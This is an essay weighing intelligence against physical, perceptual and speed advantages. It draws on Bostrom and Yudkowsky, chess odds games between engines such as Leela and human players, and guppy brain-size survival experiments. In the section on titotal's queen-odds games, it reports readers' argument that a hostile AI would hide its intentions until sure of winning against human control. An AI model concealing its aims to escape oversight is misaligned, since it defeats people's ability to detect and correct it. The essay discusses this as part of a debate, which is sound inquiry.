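# Is intelligence the decisive competitive advantage? Intelligence compared with strength, senses and speed

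## The claim that intelligence beats strength, senses and speed

People are weaker than gorillas, slower than antelopes and much worse than dogs at following a scent, yet human decisions now determine whether gorillas and antelopes have anywhere left to live. Those who consider intelligence the decisive competitive advantage attribute this power to human intelligence. Many also warn that a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human across nearly all domains, would dominate people in turn. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes a comparison he sometimes makes: people and gorillas are both primates, but people rule the planet while gorillas are close to dying out.

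Bostrom (2009) had made the claim earlier in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's question about what would change everything, which predates his book of the same name. He attributed humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth. He argued that brains made complex social organisation possible and that every invention and theory had to pass through a human mind. He concluded that brain power is "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. His broad definition of intelligence included creativity, social intuition and wisdom.

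The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told the same story as a parable. In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, the animals of five million years ago are fighting an endless war. Predators have teeth and claws, and prey defend themselves with shells, horns, venom and camouflage. When one species grows a shell, another evolves a way to crack it. Losing species die out, but none ever wins, and there is no sign that an ultimate weapon could exist. Then a soft-bodied species appears, the "Squishy Things", whose fingers cannot break a tree and whose bodies cannot get hot enough to melt metal. They go on to make steel and aircraft, manipulate DNA and cause nuclear explosions, all of which an observer judging by bodies alone would have ruled out.

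Yudkowsky was writing against readers who hear "intelligence" and picture a chess grandmaster with poor social skills. To the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replied that inventing guns took intelligence. Intelligence did give the species guns over thousands of years, but that doesn't help an unarmed person who meets an armed one this afternoon. Much of the dispute depends on which of those situations a given contest resembles.

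Both men also base their argument on a single successful species. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, largely shares their view of what made humans successful, but he concedes that *Homo sapiens* is too unusual for statistical comparison with other species to explain why its lineage evolved as it did. Humans are clever, use language, cooperate and are good with their hands, so their success alone cannot show which of those traits was responsible. Contests in which different competitors have different advantages are more informative.

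### Four kinds of advantage

A physical advantage is superiority in strength, size, numbers, weapons or material resources, such as a lion has over an unarmed person. A speed advantage means moving, reacting or deciding faster or, for populations, evolving faster. An antelope has a speed advantage over a person on foot. A perceptual advantage means being better at detecting what is there or what the opponent is doing, by senses, instruments or intercepted messages. A seal under Arctic ice has a perceptual advantage over the hunter above it because it can hear his footsteps.

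Intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and plan across many kinds of problem, and the hunter has the advantage in it. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe how the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada used it to hunt seals. They hunted where snow muffled their steps. The hunter smelled the seal's breathing hole to check that it was in use, probed its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of the opening and tethered a bit of down across the rest. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

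His harpoon could count as either intelligence or a physical advantage. Intelligence produced it, as it produced the gun in Yudkowsky's reply. But if that makes the harpoon count as intelligence, so does every human weapon, and no human contest could separate the effect of intelligence from that of physical advantages. A workable rule is to classify each advantage by when the side acquired it. Whatever a side has when the contest starts counts as what it is, so a harpoon is a physical advantage, while anything the side invents during the contest counts as intelligence.

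Some contests leave more room for invention than others. Chess is a fixed contest, in which no player can change the rules, moves or resources. In an open contest such as war, players can add new moves, tools, allies or objectives, and so change which advantages count, for example by choosing the ground or building a new weapon. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, rejected chess skill as a measure of intelligence for this reason. In real life, he wrote, plucking the opponent's queen off the board "is not illegal, it is creative".

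There is also the matter of quantity. The exchange rate between two advantages is how much of one makes up for a given deficit in the other: how many extra soldiers, say, offset a better general. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes in the same essay, recommended a tool from his own field, the production function, which gives output on a task as a function of the inputs. Applied to a contest, it makes a side's chance of winning, W, depend on its leads in intelligence (I), physical means (P), perception (S) and speed (V):

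W = f(I, P, S, V)

A side can then give up physical advantage for a little more intelligence, with its chances unchanged, at a rate equal to the ratio of two slopes, (∂W/∂I) / (∂W/∂P). The ratio differs between contests and falls to zero where a task has no headroom, meaning that better thinking can't improve the results. Noughts and crosses has no headroom between competent adults, because correct play by both ends in a draw. Yudkowsky doubted that such functions could give a single number for intelligence, because the products of thought seldom come in interchangeable units. He was willing to settle for ranking who does better with the same resources.

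### Individual minds and groups

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships, a large library and three years' food to find the North West Passage. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have fed their children for at least 700 years, as Boyd notes in *Culture*. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, and Boyd and colleagues estimate that they had two years to work out how to live there, but they never worked out enough to survive. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who reached the same island in 1903, turned to the local Netsilik people for help. They taught him to drive dog sleds, catch seals and make clothes from animal skins. His expedition came through two winters there and went on to sail the rest of the Passage.

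Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, which complicates the comparison. A second case from the same paper does not have this problem. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland. For some forty years the survivors had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered that these tools existed but could not make them, and their numbers fell. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and the population grew.

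The Polar Inuit lost part of their cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that improve over generations because people learn from one another and add to what they learned. They also lost much of their collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems, which depends on its size, communication and stored knowledge as well as on individual minds. Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear explosion is evidence for the power of collective intelligence, because behaviourally modern people were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago, yet for most of the time since then nobody had even a bronze knife.

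Boyd and colleagues conclude, against Pinker, that individual intelligence cannot by itself explain human success. This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone genius conquering a continent, but a weaker one to Pinker's view, because he counts language and cooperation among the things that make the human way of life work. Bostrom's 2009 answer also discusses collective intelligence, and lists scientific journals, patents and a larger population among the ways to raise it. The order of cause and effect is also in dispute. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced cognitive abilities evolved because natural selection favoured people who could pass culture on efficiently, which would make the clever individual partly a product of the group.

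In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further and attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, including tools, language and other people, because good performance in one context generally does not carry over to another. On that view, Franklin's officers were highly intelligent in London but much less so on King William Island. This conclusion follows from treating intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, a definition that creates a problem for the claim that intelligence is the decisive competitive advantage.

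### When the claim is true by definition

A common definition among AI researchers, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, the claim means that the side better at achieving its goals tends to achieve them, and no battle or extinction could count against that. The definition also makes the most powerful ruler the most intelligent person. Patel (2026) objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person in history.

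The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor respond by replacing intelligence, which they call a "slippery" notion, with two concepts, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They also conclude that people will keep control of advanced AI. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, the distinction is useful because it lets researchers investigate how capability and power are linked.

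Defining intelligence as the ability to learn, predict and plan also separates it from winning. A general may forecast the enemy's moves correctly, plan well and still lose to an army five times the size. This definition still involves some success, since we can recognise a good predictor only by whether its predictions come true, but an observer can check those predictions separately from the contest. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the standard method, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In base 2, a forecaster who gave the true outcome 90% scores about −0.15, one who gave it 10% scores about −3.3, and a perfect score is zero.

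Of the two, "steering" is harder to separate from winning, because steering well means getting the outcome one wanted. Differences in resources also make it harder to judge intelligence by results. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, but Yudkowsky did not want to rate it as intelligent as a human engineer merely because it had 3.85 billion years and an astronomical number of trials. Similarly, a side that wins with far more money or men may not be more intelligent.

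### The argument step by step

With intelligence and success apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. Strength, senses and speed each pay only in particular contests.
2. Intelligence can build substitutes for them, and can change the terms of the contest so that they count for less.
3. Opponents without intelligence adapt slowly.
4. So, given time and freedom to act, the more intelligent side wins.

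Bodily advantages tend to be narrow. A shell protects against teeth until something evolves to crack it, and fins are no use on land. People, by contrast, had settled almost every land habitat outside Antarctica by 5,000 years ago, without evolving fur or fins. Yet some physical advantages are general too, since numbers, food and energy help in nearly any struggle. Intelligence also has drawbacks. Pinker points out that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, a large-headed baby is dangerous to bear, and a complex organ is easy to damage. In many ways of life these drawbacks must outweigh the benefits, or big brains would be more common.

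Pinker illustrates the power to build substitutes with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The animal lies several feet down in a burrow with several exits. The hunters can tell that a burrow is occupied by a cloud of a particular insect. They fan smoke into one entrance, watch where it rises, seal those exits with earth, and put their ears to the ground. Once, after several holes had turned up nothing, a hunter used a vine to trace the burrow they couldn't see. He knotted the end and twirled it down the burrow while his companions listened for the knot. They marked the spot where they heard it, laid the vine along the ground to show the burrow's line, and found the armadillo at the next attempt.

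Rules, materials and the body limit what intelligence can achieve. A chess player can think of better moves but cannot bring in an extra queen. The Inuit had no springy wood for bows, only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short recurved bows and lashed sinew along the backs for strength. These ingenious bows still required caribou and hands that could make them. An animal with a human hunter's mind but a dolphin's body could not have lit a fire. Pinker suggests that grasping hands, freed by upright walking, helped make the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks for human ancestors.

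The best explanation for human success against animals is that the animals adapt slowly. Pinker takes this point from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who in 1987 coined the term "cognitive niche" for survival by causal reasoning and cooperation. A hunter can devise a trap in an afternoon and improve it the next day. The prey can respond only by evolving over many generations, and by then the hunters are using something else. But this argument applies to opponents that cannot think and that breed slowly. Bacteria go through a generation in hours or less. Human opponents can copy, as Amundsen did when he learned from the Netsilik, so a lead in tools may last only until the other side gets hold of one.

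The conclusion therefore depends on its conditions, time and freedom to act. Two years was too little time for Franklin's expedition to reinvent what the Inuit had developed over centuries, and a contest of reflexes may last less than a second. The conditions can also make the argument circular again, because if the more intelligent side loses, a defender can always say that it had too little time or freedom. The argument can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand how much of each is enough.

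### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that intelligence wins can mean different things. The most modest version is that, with everything else equal, the more intelligent side wins more often (∂W/∂I > 0 in the notation above). Few would deny this for most contests, though tasks without headroom are an exception.

A stronger claim is that intelligence usually outweighs other advantages, so that the leads in intelligence that actually occur tend to beat the leads in strength, senses and speed that actually occur. This claim is about how large a lead in one advantage is needed to offset a lead in another, and the answer depends on which contests are counted. Humanity's record against large animals supports it. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, adds that machines already surpass people in strength, speed and stamina, and people still run the world.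 This supports the claim less than it seems to, because machines such as cranes have no aims of their own and so don't compete with people.

The boldest claim is that enough intelligence can make up for any disadvantage in everything else. Noughts and crosses is a counterexample, so defenders of the claim need to confine it to open contests with plenty of headroom. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, comes close to making this claim. A person who plays the chess program Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win. The supplement extends this to AI systems acting in the real world, arguing that the smarter the system, the more confident we can be that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. However, Stockfish normally starts with as many pieces as its opponent, so its usual wins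 don't show how many pieces it could do without. Chess players can measure that separately.

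## Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

Chess players can measure how many pieces a difference in skill is worth by giving odds, which means the stronger player removes a knight, a rook or even the queen from their own side before the game starts. Masters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often did this because they played for money and amateurs would not bet on a hopeless game. Odds also served as an early rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed an extra rook to have a fair game against a master.

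Pieces, which chess players call material, are a physical advantage. The players can increase the handicap gradually until the stronger one scores only half the points, when the missing material exactly offsets the difference in skill. Because the rules of chess are fixed, this gives an unusually clear measure of how much material a difference in skill is worth, but skill at chess is only a narrow part of intelligence.

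*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses chess handicaps to explain what it means to be smarter than someone. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could probably beat most people after starting without a rook, because his cognitive advantage makes up for the missing piece. The wider the gap in ability, the more pieces he would have to give up for an even game. In 2024 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote the chess engine Komodo, estimated that Carlsen, playing rapid chess without a rook, would have an even game against someone rated about 2000 on Chess.com. Without his queen, and with his opponent moving first, he would be even with someone rated about 1400.

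### Turning scores into ratings

These are Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating has meaning only in comparison with other ratings on the same list, where the difference between two players predicts how they will score against each other. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a close approximation to the tables that FIDE, the international chess federation, uses. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

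P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Turned round, the formula converts a score into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 shows how this works. In 31 of its games, the engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) started without a rook against people whose FIDE ratings averaged 2166. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 22 out of 31, so P / (1 − P) is 22/9 and D is about 155. Leela therefore performed like a player rated 2166 + 155 = 2321, and a person with that rating should break even with it at rook odds. FIDE Masters are typically rated about 2300, international masters 2400 and ordinary grandmasters 2500. Thirty-one games is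 a small sample, and the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 2220 to 2460.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried to find out how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat a superhuman engine. Titotal's online ratings corresponded to about 1100 on FIDE's scale, and the opponent, Stockfish 14, had an estimated rating of 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal should have won about one in 1.3 million games played with equal material. This estimate applies the formula well beyond the evidence for it, since FIDE's 2023 regulations treat the rating difference behind a perfect score as indeterminate and list it as 800 points for convenience.

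With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, they split four games. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win, a win rate of about 2%. The few games in which Stockfish started without a knight were all hopeless for titotal.

The results are surprising given the usual piece values, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. By those values, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. Titotal's explanation was that a rook starts the game shut in a corner. Until the opponent's extra rook came into play, Stockfish was in effect playing with equal forces, and by then it had usually won back most of the deficit. Kaufman's more recent estimates agree. He regards the usual values as endgame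 values, and puts a rook at about 4 and a bishop at about 3.5 at the start of the game. Resources that a side cannot use early are worth less than a count of them suggests.

When the engine started without its queen, titotal won by a simple method, avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Exchanges increased titotal's relative advantage in material, from 39 points against 30 at the start (30% more) to 27 against 18 once all the knights and bishops had gone (50% more). They also left the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with.

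Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur should expect to lose. Titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, and that "all I need is an extra queen". On this view, no amount of intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources. People might catch a hostile AI early, while they still had the advantage of controlling the armies and the electricity supply.

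Readers objected that a clever AI would not start a war at a disadvantage comparable to a missing queen, because it would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Detecting the deception would itself be a contest of intelligence. Some also expected a machine to have a huge lead in speed and knowledge. Titotal had already granted that secrecy, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side outside chess, and that the experiment could not show what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict. The remaining claim is that a large enough material disadvantage can outweigh superior intelligence. This is a modest claim, and it is certainly right for fixed contests, since a bare king cannot checkmate anyone, however well it moves.

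A more serious objection to the numbers is that Stockfish is built for even games, in which it makes sense to choose the move that does best against the best reply. A player who is a queen down will lose to best replies whatever they do, so they need the opponent to make mistakes. Suppose such a player can choose between two moves. A solid move gives a 5% chance of saving the game. The other move sets a trap that a single accurate reply would refute, but 60% of people fall for it and end up in an even game. The trap is worth at least 0.6 × 50% = 30%, yet Stockfish plays the solid move because it evaluates the trap as if the opponent will find the refutation.

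By Kaufman's 2024 estimates, a person rated 1800 who starts without a queen would have an even game against someone rated about 1100. The rating lists and time limits differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a decent club player could have done better against titotal than Stockfish did. Some readers predicted that an engine designed for odds games would do much better still.

### Engines that expect mistakes

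The volunteers behind Leela, an open-source neural-network engine, began offering games at knight odds on the chess site Lichess in November 2023. At first they used ordinary networks with a "contempt" setting, which adjusted the engine's play for a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the engine played worse the more pieces it started without. When it started without a bishop, it seemed to play as if the bishop were still on the board, and neglected the weaknesses caused by its absence. The developers wanted the engine to reach a reasonable position from the opening while avoiding forced exchanges, which is the opposite of titotal's plan.

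They then trained networks specially for odds. As Kaufman and a fellow developer explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they had a strong network play between 100,000 and 500,000 games, starting a piece down, against networks trained to imitate people. The two sides never swapped colours, so the new network learned odds play for one side and human play for the other, and could look for moves that people tend to miss.

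The next improvement was in how Leela looks ahead. It explores a tree of possible continuations, visiting one position after another. An ordinary search gives more visits to whichever moves turn out well for the side making them, so the longer it runs, the better the imagined opponent plays. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, kept this procedure for the engine's own moves but changed it for the opponent's. After a set number of visits, N, to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops learning about the replies. From then on it picks reply a with probability

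P(a) = N(a) / N

where N(a) is how many of the first N visits went to that reply. If six of the first ten went to a natural-looking mistake and four to the correct move, the search keeps assuming the mistake 60% of the time, however bad it proves to be. The engine gets stronger as it thinks, and its imagined opponent does not.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

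| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more calculation made the ordinary engine worse, because a deep search finds the answer to every trap and the engine stops setting them. With search-contempt, it kept improving. The rules, the missing queen and the amount of searching were the same in both columns, so the difference came from better prediction of what the opponent would do. Against people online, search-contempt added about 150 Elo points. The exchange rate that titotal measured therefore depended largely on how Stockfish plays, and an engine that predicted its opponent better could give up far more material.

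### How much Leela can give away

Games at knight odds, in which the stronger player starts without a knight, show how quickly the handicap that engines can overcome has grown. In 2008 the engine Rybka lost all four games at these odds to John Meyer, a FIDE Master. The grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 in 2020, and in March 2024 another grandmaster, David Navara, beat an early version of Leela's odds engine 7–3. By December 2024 Leela was strong enough to beat the American grandmaster Awonder Liang, with six wins, one loss and seven draws. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that in 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. A third match, at queen odds and an even faster speed, was drawn.

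Leela played all its matches in that list at fast or fairly fast time limits, which favour a machine. People did better with more time. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, won a match of long games in January 2025, although Leela scored evenly in the games it started without its king's knight.

The Jerusalem tournament used a slow, classical time limit of 90 minutes for each player plus 30 seconds a move. There was prize money, and the organisers guarded against cheating. Leela ran on a home computer, played up to 12 games at once and moved at blitz speed. The rook-odds players were rated from 1900 to 2463, and 12 of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so the field was probably stronger than its average rating.

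Leela kept the positions complicated until people missed something, usually a deep tactic that a master might have found with enough time. The five people who won did so by simplifying into winning endgames. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with more than 90%. Leela did better against titled players, with a performance rating of 2417. Kaufman says this is normal, because the engine allows early draws by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept them while stronger ones play on.

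*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a public challenge in March 2026 with a bigger handicap, in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without one knight. The first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. At three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong opponents, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, an elite player with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with a score of 20–14 after losing on his first day. Felix Xie, an international master, came closest of the others, with 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were a piece ahead.

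The same challenge shows why ratings from different lists must be kept apart. Leela's performance at the slower limit came to 2582 when Kaufman used its opponents' FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 with their Lichess blitz ratings and 3036 with their Chess.com ones. The games were identical, and only the scale changed. His estimates of the rating at which a person should break even with Leela, when Leela plays White, are as follows:

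| Leela's handicap | Classical games, FIDE rating | Blitz games, Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | about 2600 | about 3200 |
| Rook | about 2400 | about 3050 |
| Queen for knight | no estimate | about 2800 |
| Queen | no estimate | about 2550 |

The classical figures date from December 2025. The blitz figures date from March 2025, except the queen-for-knight figure, which dates from a year later. In the blitz column, the figures for a knight and a queen differ by 650 Elo. The pieces differ by six points of material, so each point corresponds to about 110 Elo. An earlier estimate from Leela Chess Zero was about 70 Elo per point, and about 100 Elo for playing White.

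The best human odds-giver is much weaker than Leela at playing with fewer pieces. *LeelaPieceOdds* (Blass and Kaufman, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Nakamura gave up his queen for a knight or bishop, or sometimes slightly more. He reached a Chess.com blitz rating of about 2300, some 700 points below Leela's level at similar odds on the same scale. Nakamura is superb at chess and has a human's feel for human mistakes, so a large part of Leela's advantage over him must come from calculation.

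Results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which covers Lichess games at many handicaps, suggests that people who start winning move on to harder odds or stop, while those who lose keep trying. People may also copy the engine's fast pace and play worse than usual. The paper's rough guess is that such effects inflate the estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. Leela might still improve, however, if it studied its opponent's past games instead of relying on the mistakes people make in general.

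Greater skill cannot make up for every shortage of pieces. One reader, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat the engine Leela after about nine attempts when it started without knights or bishops. With only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, Leela had too few ways to threaten its opponent.

### What thinking time is worth

Whittington (2026), a chess programmer since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz proves nothing, because people make "dumb errors of blindness" when they have only seconds to think. He wanted games of half an hour or more. Kaufman answered that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them, but accepted that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred points in longer games.

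At rook odds, Leela performed nearly 600 Elo points better in blitz than in classical play. In blitz games of three minutes plus two seconds a move, it scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. In the classical games in Jerusalem, its rating was 2321. Over 60 moves, the blitz limit gives each player five minutes and the classical limit gives two hours, 24 times as long, so each doubling of the human's thinking time lowered Leela's performance by about 130 points on average. This is only approximate because the opponents were very different in the two sets of games, but Kaufman notes that the usual estimate for the gap between blitz and classical play is not much lower, at around 500 points.

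Human players need a smaller head start in pieces when they have more time to think. Kaufman expects a typical international master to come out slightly ahead in blitz against Leela without its queen. In a classical game, the same player breaks even when Leela starts without a rook. An hour or two of thought is therefore worth roughly the difference between a queen and a rook, about four pawns on his scale. Leela moved quickly in both kinds of game, so part of its apparent advantage in skill at blitz is an advantage in speed.

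### Material is worth more to people who can use it

A knight is worth more Elo points when the players are stronger. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that it is worth about 1000 points when the weaker player is about international master level. Kaufman, who was rated about 2400, could give a knight to someone rated 1800, meaning he would start without one of his own, so the difference there was 600. He thought an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 player, and an 1100 player could give one to a 900 player. Among average eight-year-olds, a knight might be worth 50 points.

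Extra pieces help weak players less because weak players regularly lose pieces by accident. An extra knight decides the game only if its owner can keep it, exchange the other pieces and win the ending, and a child may lose it within ten moves. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who played without his queen. In the production function, the slope ∂W/∂P depends on the skill of the side with the extra material. Skill and resources are partly complements, so having many resources does little to protect a side that cannot manage them.

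Skill can also make up for more missing pieces when the opponent makes more mistakes. One participant in the discussion with Whittington pointed out that an engine that gives up a queen for a knight cannot win, or even draw, unless its opponent makes a mistake. Leela can overcome such handicaps because even grandmasters make plenty of mistakes for a better player to exploit.

### What chess leaves out

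In chess, both players see every piece and know from the first move that they are opponents, so deception is limited to setting traps in plain view. The player with the extra rook knows exactly how large their advantage is. They can also lose and try again, as Xiong did for a day and titotal did for some 50 games, whereas a country that loses a war may not get a second attempt.

Leela can steer the game towards blocked positions where its opponent's extra material is hard to use, which is the closest chess comes to choosing the battlefield. But it cannot invent new pieces, and it cannot recruit allies because captured pieces leave the board for good. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, and a material lead counts for less than in chess. This fits titotal's view that an open contest gives the more skilful side extra ways to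 overcome a shortage of resources.

Yet the weaker thinker can also get help. A person with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela, so the organisers of the prize events had to guard against cheating. In an open contest, no rule would forbid using Stockfish.

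## Experiments with bigger-brained fish and outnumbered ants

Biologists can vary the surroundings to test how much an advantage depends on them, which is impossible in chess because the board is the same in every game. They can also breed or choose competitors that differ in one main respect. One team put large-brained and small-brained fish in streams with a predator. Another team pitted a few large ants against many small ones, on open ground and among obstacles.

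### Breeding guppies for brain size

Bird species with large brains for their size survive better in the wild, and large-brained mammals and reptiles are more likely to establish themselves when people introduce them to new places. Fish do not show the same pattern. Species also differ in many ways besides their brains. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by comparing members of a single species, the Trinidadian guppy.

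The researchers first had to breed large-brained and small-brained guppies. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. Because longer fish have heavier brains, they scored each fish by how far its brain weight was above or below that expected for its body length, then added the two parents' scores. The offspring of the top 20% of pairs founded the next large-brained generation, and the offspring of the bottom 20% founded the next small-brained one. The team did this in three separate populations, each starting from 75 pairs, in case one gave an unusual result.

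After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained fish differed in brain size by 9%, and in a sample of third-generation males the difference was nearly 14%. The large-brained fish did not have longer bodies or swim faster.

Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, so the researchers also needed to show that the large-brained fish learned better. In one test, they placed cards with two and four symbols at opposite sides of a female's tank and always put the food beside the same number. Then they showed her the cards without food and noted which one she swam towards first. Large-brained females did better. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, suggested that the small-brained fish might not have fed during training, and so had nothing to learn from, or that large-brained fish might just like the number four. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of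 evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food, so they must all have eaten, and that untrained fish from the same populations showed no significant preference. They also reported that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was a female.

These replies are convincing about learning, but a number test and a maze cover only a small part of intelligence. The large-brained fish also explored more and had a weaker hormonal response to stress, so a difference in survival might come partly from temperament.

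### Thirteen weeks with a predator

For the survival experiment, the team divided a ring-shaped glass tank, more than seven metres across, into six streams. The gravel in each sloped from water 40 cm deep up to shallows where a large fish could not hunt. The team put 800 adult guppies in each stream, with equal numbers of large-brained and small-brained fish of each sex. None had met a predator before. Six weeks later, over 99% were still alive.

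The researchers then added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the surviving guppies every week. They had decided in advance to stop when average survival dropped to about half in even the most successful of the four groups. This happened in week 20, thirteen weeks after the cichlids arrived.

| Alive at week 20 | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
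| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

About 15% more large-brained females survived than small-brained ones, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.01). The small difference between the two groups of males could easily be due to chance.

Hunger and old age are unlikely to explain the females' result, because the researchers fed the fish generously and ended the experiment before guppies normally die of age. It is more plausible that the large-brained females were better at avoiding the cichlid. By day it usually hid in a clay pipe and struck at fish that swam past, and at dusk and dawn it chased them. The team did not record the hunts systematically, so nobody knows what the large-brained females did differently. They may have spent less time approaching the predator to inspect it, a risky habit of guppies. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies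 (Poecilia reticulata)* (Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which large-brained females spent less time on these inspections, perhaps because they judged the danger faster.

Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that the males' colours cancelled out any benefit of a larger brain. Bright colours help male guppies win mates but also make them easier for predators to see, and the large-brained males happened to be more colourful than the small-brained ones. The explanation is reasonable but untested, because the experiment had no large-brained males with dull colours.

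### What a larger brain costs

A larger brain uses more energy, and the guppies seem to have supported theirs by putting less energy into other organs. Guts in the large-brained lines were 8% smaller in females and 20% smaller in males. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, tested whether these fish compensated by eating more or digesting better. They counted the pellets the fish ate and compared the energy in the food with the energy in the droppings, but found no difference in appetite or digestion. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks. They caught up by adulthood, but a guppy that stays small for longer is at greater risk, since larger fish usually survive better.

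Large-brained guppies also produce about 15% fewer offspring. A rough calculation shows how much of the benefit this takes away. Large-brained females were 1.15 times as likely to survive to week 20, and large-brained fish have 0.85 times as many young:

1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98

On these figures, a large-brained female would leave slightly fewer descendants than a small-brained one. The two numbers come from different experiments, so the exact result means little, but the benefit and the drawback are clearly of similar size. With fewer predators, the first number would fall towards 1 and the large-brained female would be worse off. Kotrschal and colleagues therefore expect small brains and fast breeding to succeed where predators are rare and food is plentiful.

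The stream experiment probably understated the disadvantages of large brains, because it used well-fed adults, which had already survived the weeks of slow growth. But scarce food could also favor large brains. If large-brained fish are better at finding food, as Kotrschal and colleagues think possible, they might benefit more from their brains in the wild than in a stream where they are fed every morning.

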